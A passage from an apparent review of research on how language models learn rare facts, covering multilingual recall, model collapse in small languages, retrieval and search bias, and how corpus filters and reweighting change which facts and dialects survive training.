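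Across all languages, the correlation between the logarithm of a fact's frequency and the probability of recalling it was weak after 10,000 training steps, 0.95 after 30,000, and 0.93 at the end of training. These figures overstate how closely frequency determines whether the model recalls a particular fact. A model either recalls a fact or doesn't, so the probabilities must be averages over many facts, which hide most of the variation between individual ones. Pooling the languages also raises the correlation, because English facts are both more frequent and better recalled.

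Liu and colleagues also tested whether frequency could predict individual facts. For each language, they chose the document count that best separated recalled facts from missed ones, and predicted recall for every fact at or above it. They describe frequency as a strong predictor for many languages, since these predictions were right 60% to 84% of the time. A simpler rule does almost as well, however. It ignores frequency and always predicts the more common outcome, which is success in English and failure in Arabic. The comparison below uses their results without the identically spelled facts:

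| Language | Facts recalled | Right predictions using frequency | Right predictions ignoring frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 81.7% | 82.2% | 81.7% |
| French | 60.4% | 62.4% | 60.4% |
| Spanish | 53.3% | 58.5% | 53.3% |
| Catalan | 40.4% | 60.4% | 59.6% |
| Russian | 31.0% | 70.2% | 69.0% |
| Chinese | 26.3% | 74.6% | 73.7% |
| Arabic | 17.5% | 82.5% | 82.5% |

Frequency still matters for the few facts that are common in a language. In Russian, the model recalled 17 of the 21 facts at or above the threshold but 319 of the 1,063 below it. But nearly all the facts fall below the threshold, and a single cut-off cannot separate the 319 that the model recalled from the rest. In Arabic, 209 of the 210 facts that the model recalled were below the threshold.

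### Rare facts that may come from English

Liu and colleagues attribute most of these unexpected successes to transfer, in which a model learns a fact in one language and can then recall it in another. When the model recalled a fact in a language other than English, it almost always recalled it in English too.

Transfer seems to favour certain kinds of fact. The rare facts that the model got right were concentrated in relations with few possible answers, such as continents and religions. In languages with non-Latin scripts, the model also did well on musical instruments and manufacturers, and many of the manufacturers are brands such as Apple that keep their English spelling. Languages in the Latin alphabet benefited across more relations, including citizenship, perhaps because their country names look alike. For example, Bulgaria is "Bulgària" in Catalan and "Bulgaristan" in Turkish.

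Lucky guesses could produce part of this pattern. A model that can interpret a question about continents has only a handful of answers to choose from, so it will often be right even if it has learned little about the country. It is much less likely to guess someone's birthplace correctly, and its accuracy on birthplace questions in Arabic was close to zero.

The researchers also compared the model's internal vectors for each question with those for the English version. The vectors were more similar for the rare facts the model recalled than for the rare facts it missed. Transfer from English would produce this difference, but the timing fits poorly, because the difference became clear only after about 50,000 steps, while accuracy on the recalled facts in Arabic, Greek and Korean had passed 60% by step 20,000. The vectors for missed facts also moved closer to English during training, but the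 model did not get better at recalling those facts.

The model may learn facts in Ukrainian from Russian text as well as English. It learned rare facts in Ukrainian at nearly the same pace as in Russian, which has a similar alphabet and far more text in Dolma. To measure how much each source contributes, researchers would have to remove the English or Russian documents about a fact and retrain the model. Liu and colleagues leave this to future work.

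This test uses only facts that exist in all 12 languages, so it cannot show how well models learn local knowledge. Such knowledge probably gains least from transfer, because a model cannot carry over a fact that is missing from its training text in other languages. For example, if only Greenlandic texts record who founded a village school, English documents do not help a model answer that question. The founder is also hard to guess, because many names are plausible. A model could therefore answer questions in Greenlandic about world capitals and still fail almost all questions about Greenlandic villages.

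### What speakers experience

Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys (2025), in *Alignment Debt*, surveyed 411 AI users in Kenya and Nigeria about the extra work that AI systems cause them. They could classify the problems of 385 respondents:

| Kind of problem | Respondents affected |
|---|---|
| Culture and language, such as misunderstood accents or Western assumptions | 51.9% |
| Infrastructure, such as slow connections or expensive data | 43.1% |
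| Knowledge, such as unreliable or locally irrelevant answers | 33.8% |
| Interaction, such as having to learn special ways of writing prompts | 14.0% |

People cope with the first kind of problem by rephrasing their requests, avoiding a language or dialect, or adopting a more "standard" tone. Of those who reported problems with knowledge, 91.5% checked the answers they received, compared with 80.8% of the others. The survey relies on self-reports, so it can't show how much of the trouble comes from missing training text. It also covers only people who use AI, so it leaves out anyone who gave up on it or never had access.

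Roy and Roy describe similar obstacles for Bengali speakers who are learning to program, based on published research rather than interviews with learners. A student who gets an explanation in English must work out both the language and the programming error. Models can also answer in Bengali, but Roy and Roy cite a 2025 evaluation of ten open models that found lower scores in Bengali than in English. In rural Bangladesh, only 36.5% of people use the internet, compared with 71.4% in cities, so many learners could not use an online tutor even if its Bengali were perfect. Roy and Roy therefore favour tools that work offline.

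### When models write in small languages

A shortage of text could become worse if people use models to fill it. If a model writes poor text in a small language and someone publishes it, a later model may learn from that text and write worse text, which continues the cycle.

Greenlandic Wikipedia shows how the first part of this cycle can happen. On 12 September 2025, Wikimedia's Language Committee accepted a proposal to close the site. According to the decision, reproduced in *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia*, only one or two Greenlandic users had contributed in two decades. Most articles were short or unintelligible. Early experimental translation programs and, more recently, tools such as Google Translate had often produced nonsense, which the committee feared could misrepresent the language. The only active administrator, who had studied Greenlandic academically, had to find and delete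 the nonsense.

Besides machine-written text, the committee cited a lack of users and an apparently negative attitude to the project in Greenland as reasons for closing the site. Developers commonly train models on Wikipedia, so when a language has little other text online, a bad Wikipedia could make up much of a model's training text in that language. The committee's decision does not show, however, that any later model learned from the nonsense on the site.

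Larger Wikipedia editions have more people to catch mistakes than Greenlandic Wikipedia, where one person did that work. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding Hallucinations to Wikipedia Articles* reports that Wikipedia editors found errors introduced by some AI-assisted translations. A non-profit organisation had paid translators to produce them as part of its work to expand Wikipedia.

Machine-written text also appears outside Wikipedia. *Losing our Tail, Again* (Vanmassenhove, 2025) cites research showing that machine translation already makes up a substantial part of the web's multilingual text. *The Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that AI had generated about 30% of internet content by 2025. The share in any one small language could be much higher or lower.

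### How copying removes rare words

Researchers use the term "model collapse" for several kinds of damage that occur when models learn from the output of earlier models. One is the loss of rare items, which needs nothing more than chance. Consider a simulation with these rules:

1. A corpus contains 10,000 sentences, and each rare word appears in one or more of them.
2. A model learns exactly how common each word is.
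3. It writes 10,000 new sentences, using each word with the probability it has learned.
4. The new sentences replace the old corpus, and the next model learns from them.

A word that appears once has a probability of 1 in 10,000 of appearing in any new sentence. The chance that it appears in none of them is (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 37%. If that happens, the next model gives the word a probability of zero and it can never return. The chance of having disappeared grows with every generation:

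| Sentences with the word at the start | Gone after 1 generation | Gone after 5 | Gone after 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 73% | 84% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 21% | 42% |
| 20 | almost 0% | 0.2% | 3% |
| 100 | almost 0% | almost 0% | almost 0% |

In this model, common words have no built-in advantage. A word that appears once may become more common by chance, and its frequency stays the same on average, but if it disappears, it can't return. The same would be true of a fact that the corpus states once.

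Real models often prefer common words, which speeds up the loss. Vanmassenhove describes translation systems that usually translated "president" as the masculine French *président* instead of the feminine *présidente*. When researchers repeatedly trained systems on generated translations, the feminine plural *présidentes* disappeared. Even a language with plenty of text, such as French, can lose rare forms this way.

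### Does keeping human text prevent the loss?

The usual reply to these fears is that developers can keep the human text. Jarvis and colleagues cite several researchers who found that models can stabilise when enough real data stays in the mixture. They also discuss a 2025 position paper in which Schaeffer and others argue that the most dramatic collapses often occur in experiments that replace all the old data in every round.

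A small change to the simulation shows why keeping human text helps. Suppose a rare word has frequency p in the human text, and human text makes up a share h of every new corpus. Suppose also that each model uses the word only r times as often as the corpus it learned from. If x is the word's current frequency in the corpus, then

next frequency = hp + (1 − h)rx

The first term never disappears, so neither does the word. After many generations, its frequency settles at

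x = hp / (1 − (1 − h)r)

If models use the word half as often as it appears in their training data, r is 0.5. The word then keeps 95% of its original frequency when 90% of the corpus is human, 67% when half is human, and 18% when a tenth is human. With no human text, its frequency halves in every generation. Human text prevents the word from vanishing, but at 18% of an already low frequency, it may be too rare for a model to learn.

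The share of human text therefore matters a lot, and Jarvis and colleagues expect it to fall faster in small languages. They argue that the amount of human writing online depends on a community's resources, while almost anyone can generate text cheaply. Suppose a large language has 1 billion human-written pages and gains 300 million generated ones, while a small language has 1 million and gains 3 million. Human text would then make up 77% of the large language's pages and 25% of the small one's. Jarvis and colleagues concede that if every language had the same share of generated text, large languages might suffer first, because the damage grows with the amount of data.

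Their own experiment only weakly supports the claim that small languages collapse first. They added generated text to samples from several languages and measured how predictable the sentences were to GPT-2, an old and mainly English model. Predictability shifted most in Swedish and Polish, which have far more text online than Albanian, which they also tested. Predictability also does not show which words or facts a language would lose.

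Some researchers think repeated copying could be useful, because a language tends to become more regular and easier to learn as people pass it from one generation to the next. Jarvis and colleagues also consider whether copying would remove false statements, since errors vary and no single one should dominate. But a translation program can make the same mistake thousands of times, and Krestnikov's small models did not favour the truth over errors that followed a consistent rule.

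The claim that human text prevents model collapse remains largely untested for languages with little of it. Most of the experiments Jarvis and colleagues reviewed used theoretical models, highly controlled datasets or languages with plenty of data. Schaeffer and others accept that rare data can disappear and that smaller groups may suffer most. Their more reassuring conclusions assume plentiful real text.

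Keeping human-written text also requires knowing which text is human-written. Automatic detectors could discard authentic but unusual writing, and few people may be available to check their decisions. Without such checks, even a sensible measure such as sampling a small language more often could repeat the errors in machine-generated text.

### Who controls the text

Some communities that speak small languages object to giving their text away, though publishing more of it seems the obvious way to improve models in those languages. Developers in Inuit Nunangat, the Inuit homeland in Canada, want Inuktitut technology to remain community-owned, partly to guard against malicious uses of AI. Baker (2026) reports in *Inuktitut AI technology still vital amidst global slowdown, Northern developers say* that they are continuing their own projects while leading figures in AI call for a pause.

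Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, takes a similar approach. It has built speech recognition for the Māori language from community members' recordings, and it licenses its data on terms meant to keep the benefits with Māori. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance set out this approach more generally in its 2019 CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance, which are collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. Under these principles, a company wrongs a community by adding its stories to a corpus without permission, even if this improves the model's output in the community's language.

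If a community keeps control of its recordings and texts by leaving them out of general corpora, the most widely used chatbots will probably remain poor in its language, and its members may have to use English instead. A system that looks up documents could use a private collection without adding it to a corpus, though the model would still need to read the language well. Jarvis and colleagues describe communities under the opposite pressure, which publish machine-written text because they fear their language will otherwise make up even less of the data.

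Community collections could also help distinguish human text from generated text. A community that records who said or wrote each item, and when, knows that its text came from people. Developers need such text to prevent model collapse, so the community has some power to set the terms on which they use it.

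## Retrieval as a substitute for memory

A language model that can look up a document does not need to have memorised its contents. In retrieval, a program fetches documents when a user asks a question, and the model reads them before it answers. A fact that appears on a single page could then be as easy to get right as one that appears on a million. Experiments show that retrieval helps most with rare facts, but many search programs are themselves better at finding well-known subjects.

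### From question to answer

Suppose a user asks which bassist helped to form the Scottish band Love and Money. The answer is Bobby Paterson. A typical system handles the question in five steps, and it can lose the answer at any of them:

1. **Index.** Before anyone asks anything, the system splits its documents into passages and stores them in a searchable form. If no passage mentions the band's founders, the later steps cannot supply the name.
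2. **Search.** A fast program picks perhaps 100 passages out of millions. The band's name consists of common words, so the results may be about marriage and household budgets.
3. **Ranking.** A slower program, the reranker, often reorders these passages, and only the top few go to the model. Passages about more famous Scottish bands may take all the places.
4. **Reading.** The model may overlook the right passage among the others.
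5. **Answer.** The model may name a bassist it remembers instead of the one in the passage.

Keyword search, one of the two main ways to search, looks for passages that contain the question's words. It usually uses a formula called BM25, which gives rare words more weight. If n of the N passages in the index contain a word, its weight is roughly log(N/n). In an index of a million passages, a word that appears in half of them gets a weight of about 0.7, and one that appears in ten gets about 11.5. An unusual surname therefore gets a high weight even if the person is little known.

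A dense retriever instead uses a neural network to turn the question and each passage into vectors, then picks the passages whose vectors are most similar to the question's. It can match "doctor" with "physician", which keyword search cannot. But the network learned to produce vectors by training on text, so it may poorly represent names that were rare or absent in that text.

### The first experiments

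To test reading separately from search, Kandpal and colleagues gave GPT-Neo models 300 words from Wikipedia that contained the answer to each question in Natural Questions. Accuracy rose sharply, and the usual trend reversed. The models did better on questions with few relevant training documents than on questions with many. Human raters had shown the same pattern. Rare facts are evidently not harder for a model to use once it has the right text.

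The researchers then used BM25 to retrieve three Wikipedia paragraphs for each question. The models answered more accurately than from memory at every frequency, and again improved most on rare questions. However, BM25 was somewhat less likely to find the answer when the training corpus contained few relevant documents, so accuracy still depended mildly on frequency.

*When Not to Trust Language Models* introduced PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions on subjects ranging from famous to obscure, measured by Wikipedia page views. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, a version of GPT-3 got 19% right from memory. A GPT-Neo model with only 2.7 billion parameters got more of them right when given one retrieved paragraph per question.

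Retrieval also broke some answers that GPT-3 had got right from memory. The last column shows how often the paragraph, which a dense retriever called Contriever had chosen, contained an accepted answer:

| From memory | With retrieval | Share of questions | Answer in the paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 24% | 83% |
| Wrong | Right | 17% | 88% |
| Right | Wrong | 10% | 14% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 49% | 11% |

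Retrieval raised accuracy from 34% to 41%, but using it only when it helped would have raised accuracy to 51%. The researchers tried to approximate this by retrieving only for subjects whose page views fell below a threshold, set separately for each kind of question. Their best version had GPT-3 write its own passage before answering questions about popular subjects. It reached 46.5%, 5.3 percentage points higher than the best method that treated all questions alike.

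The table suggests that retrieval did harm mainly by supplying bad paragraphs. With a better search program, there would be less reason to rely on the model's memory, even for famous subjects.

### How much of the frequency effect remains

*NanoKnow* tested the same idea in 2026 with a stricter way of counting. For each question, the researchers searched nanochat's training corpus of 97 million educational web documents for the 100 best keyword matches. They kept the documents that contained the accepted answer, then used another language model to filter out those that didn't answer the question. This removes many of the irrelevant documents that Kandpal and colleagues' method counted, but the count can't exceed 100.

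The questions fell into four bands: rare (1 to 5 documents), low (6 to 20), medium (21 to 50) and high (51 or more). When the models with about 2 billion parameters answered from memory, their accuracy more than doubled from the rare band to the high one. Accuracy still rose with frequency when they received a 200-word extract from a training document that contained the answer, but much less steeply.

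Overall, the extract raised the accuracy of one 2.2-billion-parameter model from 28.3% to 52.8% on Natural Questions, and from 22.8% to 58.7% on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. Models with 561 million parameters answered only about 2% of questions correctly even with the extract, so retrieval does not help a model with poor reading comprehension.

The trend reversed for Kandpal and colleagues but only flattened here, and it is not clear why. One possible reason is that they used Wikipedia passages chosen for the questions, while the *NanoKnow* extracts came from general web pages, which may explain the answer less clearly.

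*NanoKnow* also reports that models answer questions about a supplied passage more accurately when the answer appeared in their pretraining data. Given SQuAD's original passages, the 2.2-billion-parameter model got 77.9% of questions right if the training corpus contained the answer and 73.7% if it apparently did not. The gap grew from 4 points to 11 when answers had to match the accepted wording exactly. Part of the gap may therefore come from long or unusual answers, which are harder both to find in a corpus and to reproduce word for word.

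Irrelevant passages had a larger effect. These are the results for a model with 1.9 billion parameters on Natural Questions, with the useful passage placed first:

| Text supplied | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 22.6% |
| One irrelevant passage | 19.4% |
| The useful passage | 49.2% |
| The useful passage and one irrelevant one | 44.7% |
| The useful passage and four irrelevant ones | 37.8% |

The irrelevant passages came from documents that ranked highly in the search but did not contain the answer. Giving a model more search results makes it more likely that one of them contains the answer, but also adds distracting passages. Models much larger than nanochat may be less affected by them.

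### When a document contradicts memory

Retrieval can correct a model's memory only if the model follows the retrieved document. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) tested this by repeating a 2023 experiment with 31 open models and 218 countries. They gave the models false statements, such as "The capital of Poland is London", and then asked for the country's capital. On average, the models answered with the memorised capital 30% of the time.

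17 of the 31 models gave the memorised answer clearly more often for countries whose names appear often in general English text, which the researchers used as a proxy for training frequency. The effect was absent in two of the largest models, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. These models were reportedly trained on 36 trillion tokens, so they may have learned even the rarest countries thoroughly. The proxy may also be a poor match for their training text.

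If the same is true of real documents, retrieval should easily correct errors about obscure subjects, because the model has little memory to override. Several small models could not name the author of a single book in the test, even when they were given no false statement. But for the same reason, a false page about an obscure subject would easily mislead a model. With a famous subject, the greater risk is that the model repeats an outdated answer. Fouilhé and colleagues give the example of the men's football world champions, who were Argentina until Spain beat them in the 2026 final.

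But wording mattered more than frequency. Qwen3-14B never gave the memorised capital when the prompt used a plain question-and-answer format, but gave it 95% of the time when the prompt ended with "Of course, the capital of Poland is" or the equivalent for another country. When the researchers replaced the single false sentence with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens, all 31 models followed the supplied text more often, by a median of 19 points. Retrieved documents are more like these passages, so the single-sentence test probably overstates how often models would ignore them.

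### Whether search favours the well known

Dense retrievers find answers about famous subjects much more often than answers about obscure ones. In *RPDR*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) grouped PopQA questions by the frequency of their subject and measured how often at least one of the top ten retrieved passages contained an accepted answer. The paper does not give a unit for these frequencies, but elsewhere it measures popularity by monthly page views.

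| Search method | Long tail (10–100) | Infrequent (100–10,000) | Frequent (over 10,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 (keywords) | 62.6% | 46.2% | 53.8% |
| Contriever | 52.3% | 53.3% | 80.0% |
| NV-Embed | 55.0% | 63.5% | 89.9% |
| RPDR | 74.5% | 76.8% | 81.3% |

NV-Embed, a large dense retriever, did 35 points worse on the long tail than on frequent subjects. Keyword search did best on the long tail, as expected, since it gives rare words more weight.

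Researchers made RPDR by training Contriever further on 22,000 generated questions about obscure subjects. The added training raised its score by 22 points on rare subjects and didn't lower it on frequent ones, so dense retrievers' weakness on rare subjects seems to come largely from their training. RPDR could tell Pope John XIX from Pope John X but had trouble with unusual spellings, such as Ernő Noskó. Sending some questions to keyword search instead improved the results further.

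A retriever can also consistently miss a relevant document. Taghavi, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) call these cases blind spots in *With Argus Eyes*. They chose subjects at random and searched for each one using Wikipedia paragraphs about related subjects. For example, a paragraph on Romanesque architecture should lead to a Romanesque church. The target counted as found if it ranked in the top 50 of 800 candidates, and the other 799 had no direct link to the search topic. Contriever succeeded about 11% of the time, not far above the 6% expected by chance.

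That figure is weak evidence about ordinary questions, which usually name their subject. More usefully, Taghavi and colleagues could predict fairly well from a subject's vector alone whether a retriever would miss it. They improved search results by adding background from Wikipedia to documents about subjects the retriever was likely to miss. They did not show that these subjects are the rare ones, and the method depends on Wikipedia covering them.

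Search can also favour the better-known of two answers. Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2026), in *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models*, gave eight dense retrievers pairs of sentences that differed only in the answer, as "Dante was born in Florence" differs from "Dante was born in Rome". They measured how strongly each retriever's underlying language model expected one answer over the other:

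expectation = log p(usual answer) − log p(alternative)

The higher this number, the more the retriever favoured the sentence with the usual answer, with correlations from 0.21 to 0.52. This preference is useful when the alternative is false, but the retrievers also favoured familiar answers on a separate set of questions where all the answers were correct.

This could matter for disputed facts like those in ElephantBench. If a retriever's language model was trained mostly on text that gives one date for an event, the retriever may rank pages with the other date lower, and the model that writes the answer may never receive them. Avigad and colleagues used short artificial sentences and one-token answers, so the size of the effect on real pages is unknown.

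No ranking method can find a source that the index lacks. Some records are missing from every index because nobody digitised them, but ordinary web collections have gaps too. *NanoKnow* searched the educational web pages used to train nanochat and found no supporting document for about a third of the questions in Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches. One of the unsupported questions was who sang "I Ran All the Way Home" (the Impalas). A wider collection would probably contain the answer.

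### A preference for English documents

When an index contains several languages, English has an advantage in both retrieval and reranking. *Enhancing Multilingual RAG Systems with Debiased Language Preference-Guided Query Fusion* (2026) measures how far documents rise in the results after they are translated into the language of the question. By this measure, the retriever often favoured English documents even over documents in the question's language. *All Languages Matter* (2026) reports that about 60% of the documents one reranker selected were in English or the language of the question. That share alone does not prove bias, since English documents may contain more of the answers.

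*Linguistic Nepotism* (2025) separates the effect of language from that of content by comparing English documents with their machine translations. When models answered questions in English, they were more likely to cite the English versions, especially when the alternative was in a low-resource language. They often cited an irrelevant English document over a relevant one in another language. Poor translation may explain some of this, but a model could still pass over the right page in a speaker's own language after a search has found it.

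### Systems that search repeatedly

Many current assistants work as agents that can search, read the results and search again with different words, so they have several chances to find an obscure page. *DeepSearchQA* (2026) tested agents on questions that ask for a complete list of items. Google's Gemini Deep Research scored 81.9% on F1, a measure that gives partial credit for incomplete lists, but got only 66.1% of the lists entirely right. An agent that finds nine of ten items and adds no wrong ones still has an F1 of about 95%.

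The missing items were often the obscure ones, though agents also added wrong items to otherwise complete lists. GPT-5 Pro had a similar gap of about 13 points, but newer models may do better.

More searching does not reliably solve the problem. In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, Liu and Zhu (2026) compared six agents on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of questions with hard-to-find answers. They found only a weak link between the amount of searching and the quality of the answers. The agents often found useful evidence early, then kept searching for little gain. The best agents repeated themselves far less than the others.

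Choosing where to look seems to be harder. *Explore Before Committing* (2026) attributes about 78% of failed attempts on the related BrowseComp test to agents that never found a reliable search direction. None of these tests measures how often the answers appear in training text. A model that was never trained on text about a subject may choose worse search terms, but nobody has measured this yet.

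### Does retrieval widen perspectives?

In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) measured how many different claims models make about a topic. They gave 27 models 200 differently worded requests, such as asking for an essay, on each of 155 topics. These included general topics, such as democracy, and people and events from 12 countries. The models wrote 1.7 million answers, which another language model split into 70 million separate claims.

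A program then grouped claims with the same meaning, placing two together if each implied the other. If pᵢ is the share of claims in group i, the diversity is

D = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Four equally common claims give a diversity of 4. If one of the four makes up 70% of the total and the others 10% each, the diversity falls to about 2.6. The researchers also adjusted for sample size, because a larger sample includes more rare claims.

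Average diversity was about 940 when models answered from memory and about 1,600 when they also read passages from the top 20 Google results. The top 40 web pages scored about 3,110. GPT-5 came closest with 2,621, so the web pages were at least 18.7% more diverse than any model. Most model families became more diverse over time.

Part of the gain from retrieval comes from the experiment's design, because the researchers shuffled the relevant passages to vary what the models read. A system that always supplied the same top passages would probably gain less. The researchers also measured diversity across 200 answers, while someone who asks once sees only one.

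The measure counts false claims as well as true ones, so a higher score is not always better. Small models scored higher than large ones, but on ElephantBench larger models were better at giving both accounts of a disputed fact. Some of the small models' extra variety may therefore be mistakes. The measure also counts claims rather than perspectives, so an answer could list many facts and still interpret them all in the same way.

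Retrieval helped general topics and topics from the United States, India, Russia, France and China more than topics from other countries. The gain was larger where the search results were more diverse, with a correlation of 0.73 across the 12 countries and the general topics. Wright and colleagues searched from a US location, which may have left out sources from other countries. They also chose only topics with a reasonably developed English Wikipedia article, so their results do not cover the most obscure subjects.

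The researchers matched the models' claims to Wikipedia articles in English and in the local language to see whose knowledge the models reflected. For five of eight countries, the claims covered significantly more of what the English articles said than of what the local ones said, and no country showed the opposite. All the requests were in English, so the result may differ for people who ask in their own language.

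Wright and colleagues warn that the benefit of retrieval may depend on people continuing to write web pages. If generated text comes to dominate the web, searches would increasingly return claims that models already generate.

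## Filtering and reweighting the training data

Retrieval doesn't change what the model itself has memorized, but developers can do so by changing how often each kind of text appears in training, which researchers call reweighting. All developers already do this when they filter raw web pages into a corpus, because they discard most of the pages. The developers of C4, one of the corpora in which Kandpal and colleagues counted documents, cut 1.4 trillion tokens of English web text to 156 billion. Each remaining page became about nine times as large a share of the text, and any fact that appeared only on discarded pages was lost from the corpus.

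### Blocklists, duplicates and quality scores

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) describes C4's filters. The filters dropped lines without closing punctuation, pages with fewer than five sentences, and pages that a program rated less than 99% likely to be in English. They also dropped every page that contained a word on a blocklist of "bad" words, which was originally meant to keep such words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions.

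Removing duplicates, which cut Olmo 3's filtered web pages by three-quarters, also changes how often facts appear. Suppose one fact appears on a page with 1,000 copies and on five other pages, while another appears on only five pages. The first is 201 times as common before deduplication and 1.2 times as common afterwards. This usually helps rare facts, since popular pages tend to have the most copies. But a village history that appears only as 20 copies of one page drops from 20 exposures to one.

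A third kind of filter scores pages for quality. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt the one OpenAI had used for GPT-3 from its published description. They took 240 million words from books, Wikipedia and web pages popular on Reddit as good examples, and 240 million words of random web text as bad ones. A program then learned a weight w for each word or short phrase, positive if it is more typical of the good examples. A page's score is

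quality = σ(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …)

where x₁, x₂ and so on measure how often each phrase appears on the page, b is a constant and σ is again the logistic function, so scores lie between 0 and 1. The score measures resemblance to the chosen examples and nothing else.

The researchers scored 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. Among opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than those about food, and using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points. Newspapers from wealthier, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher, but each effect was modest. Scores were 1 point higher where house prices were twice as high, and the school and neighbourhood factors together explained 14% of the variation between schools.

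High scores did not indicate accuracy. Articles from unreliable news outlets scored as well as those from reliable ones, and Pulitzer-winning poetry and plays scored below fan fiction.

### Whose text disappears

Dodge and colleagues isolated the effect of the blocklist by comparing C4 with a version made without the list. The list removed 8% of the documents but 21% of the tokens, presumably because a long page has more chances to contain a listed word. They sorted 100,000 of the removed documents into 50 groups by topic. Groups with mostly sexual content held only 31% of these documents, and others covered medicine, science, law and politics.

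The list was especially likely to remove pages that mentioned sexual orientation. In a sample of these pages, the researchers found that 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were harmless, including several about same-sex marriage or dating. Most of the sample was the kind of text the list was meant to remove.

The blocklist removed 42% of the documents classified as African American English and 32% of those classified as Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those classified as White-aligned English. The classifications came from a program trained on tweets and on census data for the places where people posted them.

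This program often mislabels web pages. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) asked three native speakers of the dialect, which the paper calls African American Language, to read C4 texts that the program had labeled as that dialect. The readers found features of the dialect in 45% of the texts the program labeled with 50% to 60% confidence, but in only 23% of those it labeled with more than 90% confidence. Many of the texts without these features were lists of search terms and rappers' names. The 42% removal rate was therefore calculated partly on pages that were not written in the dialect.

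Deas and colleagues also used this program to measure the dialect's share of 12 corpora. The share ranged from 0.18% of documents in RedPajama-v2, which is lightly filtered, to 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, the educational web pages that Gu and colleagues mixed with their biographies. Of 16 automatic filters for language, toxicity or quality, 13 scored text in the dialect lower than text in the English associated with white Americans. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as an example of good writing.

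Switching the filters off would add little everyday speech. Most of the filters scored transcripts of conversations higher than tweets or hip-hop lyrics, but few such transcripts are online. The native speakers found features of the dialect in some C4 texts, but judged 51% of those texts unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Some came from companies' social media accounts.

In a more recent audit, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) tested four filters on sentences from about 100,000 web pages. They report that the C4 blocklist flagged 76.8% of sentences mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. It also flagged 61.4% of sentences mentioning women, 47.3% of those mentioning men, and 99.3% of those mentioning Central Americans.

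These percentages cover only sentences that at least one of the four filters flagged. The blocklist flagged almost every sentence about Central Americans that any filter flagged, but the percentages don't measure how often sentences about Central Americans trigger a filter. The filters also differed. A list of racist and misogynist slurs flagged transgender mentions slightly less often than cisgender ones, and a toxicity classifier flagged only 8.1% of the sentences about Central Americans.

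Two linguistics students read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged. The sample was chosen to include many sentences on which the automatic systems disagreed, so the figure may not hold for flagged text in general.

*What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) finds that quality filters leave most toxic text in place and mainly affect mentions of men. Different kinds of filter remove text about different groups, so a developer cannot assume that an audit of one kind applies to another.

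Training without filters also makes rare facts harder to learn, because it leaves in junk of the kind Allen-Zhu and Li tested. Filtering out that junk helps, provided the filter does not remove the facts too.

### Keeping fewer facts, or shortening them

Developers can also reweight text to help a model learn from a small source. One way is to raise the source's share of the training data, but this leaves a smaller share for everything else. Gu and colleagues trained a 410-million-parameter model on data that included biographies of 1.28 million invented people. Even a 30% share of biographies was too low for the model to learn them, and at that share its average score on five general tests was 2.09 points below that of a model trained without biographies. The researchers were willing to accept a drop of only 2 points.

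Their first remedy was to discard some of the people at random and repeat the rest more often. If a source contains S equally common facts, each makes up 1/S of it, so the researchers' power law for the critical mixing ratio becomes

critical share ∝ S / M^(α+1)

where M is the model's size and α a constant, as before. Halving the number of people should therefore halve the share needed. The results were abrupt:

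| People kept | Accuracy | Approximate accuracy for the people kept |
|---|---|---|
| 62.5% | near 0% | near 0% |
| 56.25% | 39.8% | 71% |
| 50% | 37.5% | 75% |
| 25% | 23.5% | 94% |

The last column is based on the assumption that the scores cover all 1.28 million people, including those the researchers discarded. That would explain why keeping a quarter of the people gives a score just under 25%. General test scores stayed within the limit.

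The best result came from removing 560,000 people from the training data. Keeping 80,000 more would have made the model lose the facts about nearly everyone. This threshold changes with the size of the model, so a developer would probably have to find it by trial and error.

The method preserves some facts by removing others from the training data, so the model never learns them. This does no harm when the people are invented, but in an archive of a minority's letters and interviews, it would determine whose lives the model could learn about. Choosing people at random would at least give everyone the same chance of being included, whereas keeping the best-known people would repeat the imbalance the method is supposed to correct. Training a larger model requires discarding less data, and a system with retrieval could keep the discarded documents in its index.

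The second remedy keeps everyone in the training data and adds a short line about each person. Gu and colleagues tested it on Wikipedia biographies of 275,000 real people, each with ten paraphrases. They continued pretraining a 410-million-parameter model on the Pile, with biographies making up 10% of the text. Each added line gave only a name, a birth date and an occupation, in a fixed format.

The model learned four times as many facts when the added compact lines contained a tenth as many tokens as the biographies, and 20 times as many when they contained three-tenths as many. Discarding half of the people while keeping the biographies' share at 10% gave a fourfold gain. All of these gains are relative to a low baseline. The compact lines did not noticeably harm the model's general abilities, but raising the biographies' share to 20% worsened its predictions on the Pile so much that the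 researchers stopped the run early.

Simple arithmetic shows where the gain comes from. Let k be the length of a biography divided by the length of a compact line, and let τ be the number of added tokens divided by the number of tokens in the biographies. If the total share stays fixed, the facts in the compact lines become more frequent by a factor of

(1 + kτ) / (1 + τ)

With k = 10, this gives about 1.8 for τ = 0.1 and 3.1 for τ = 0.3, close to the twofold and threefold increases that the paper reports. A threefold increase in frequency can lead a model to learn 20 times as many facts because it lifts many of them over the threshold at once.

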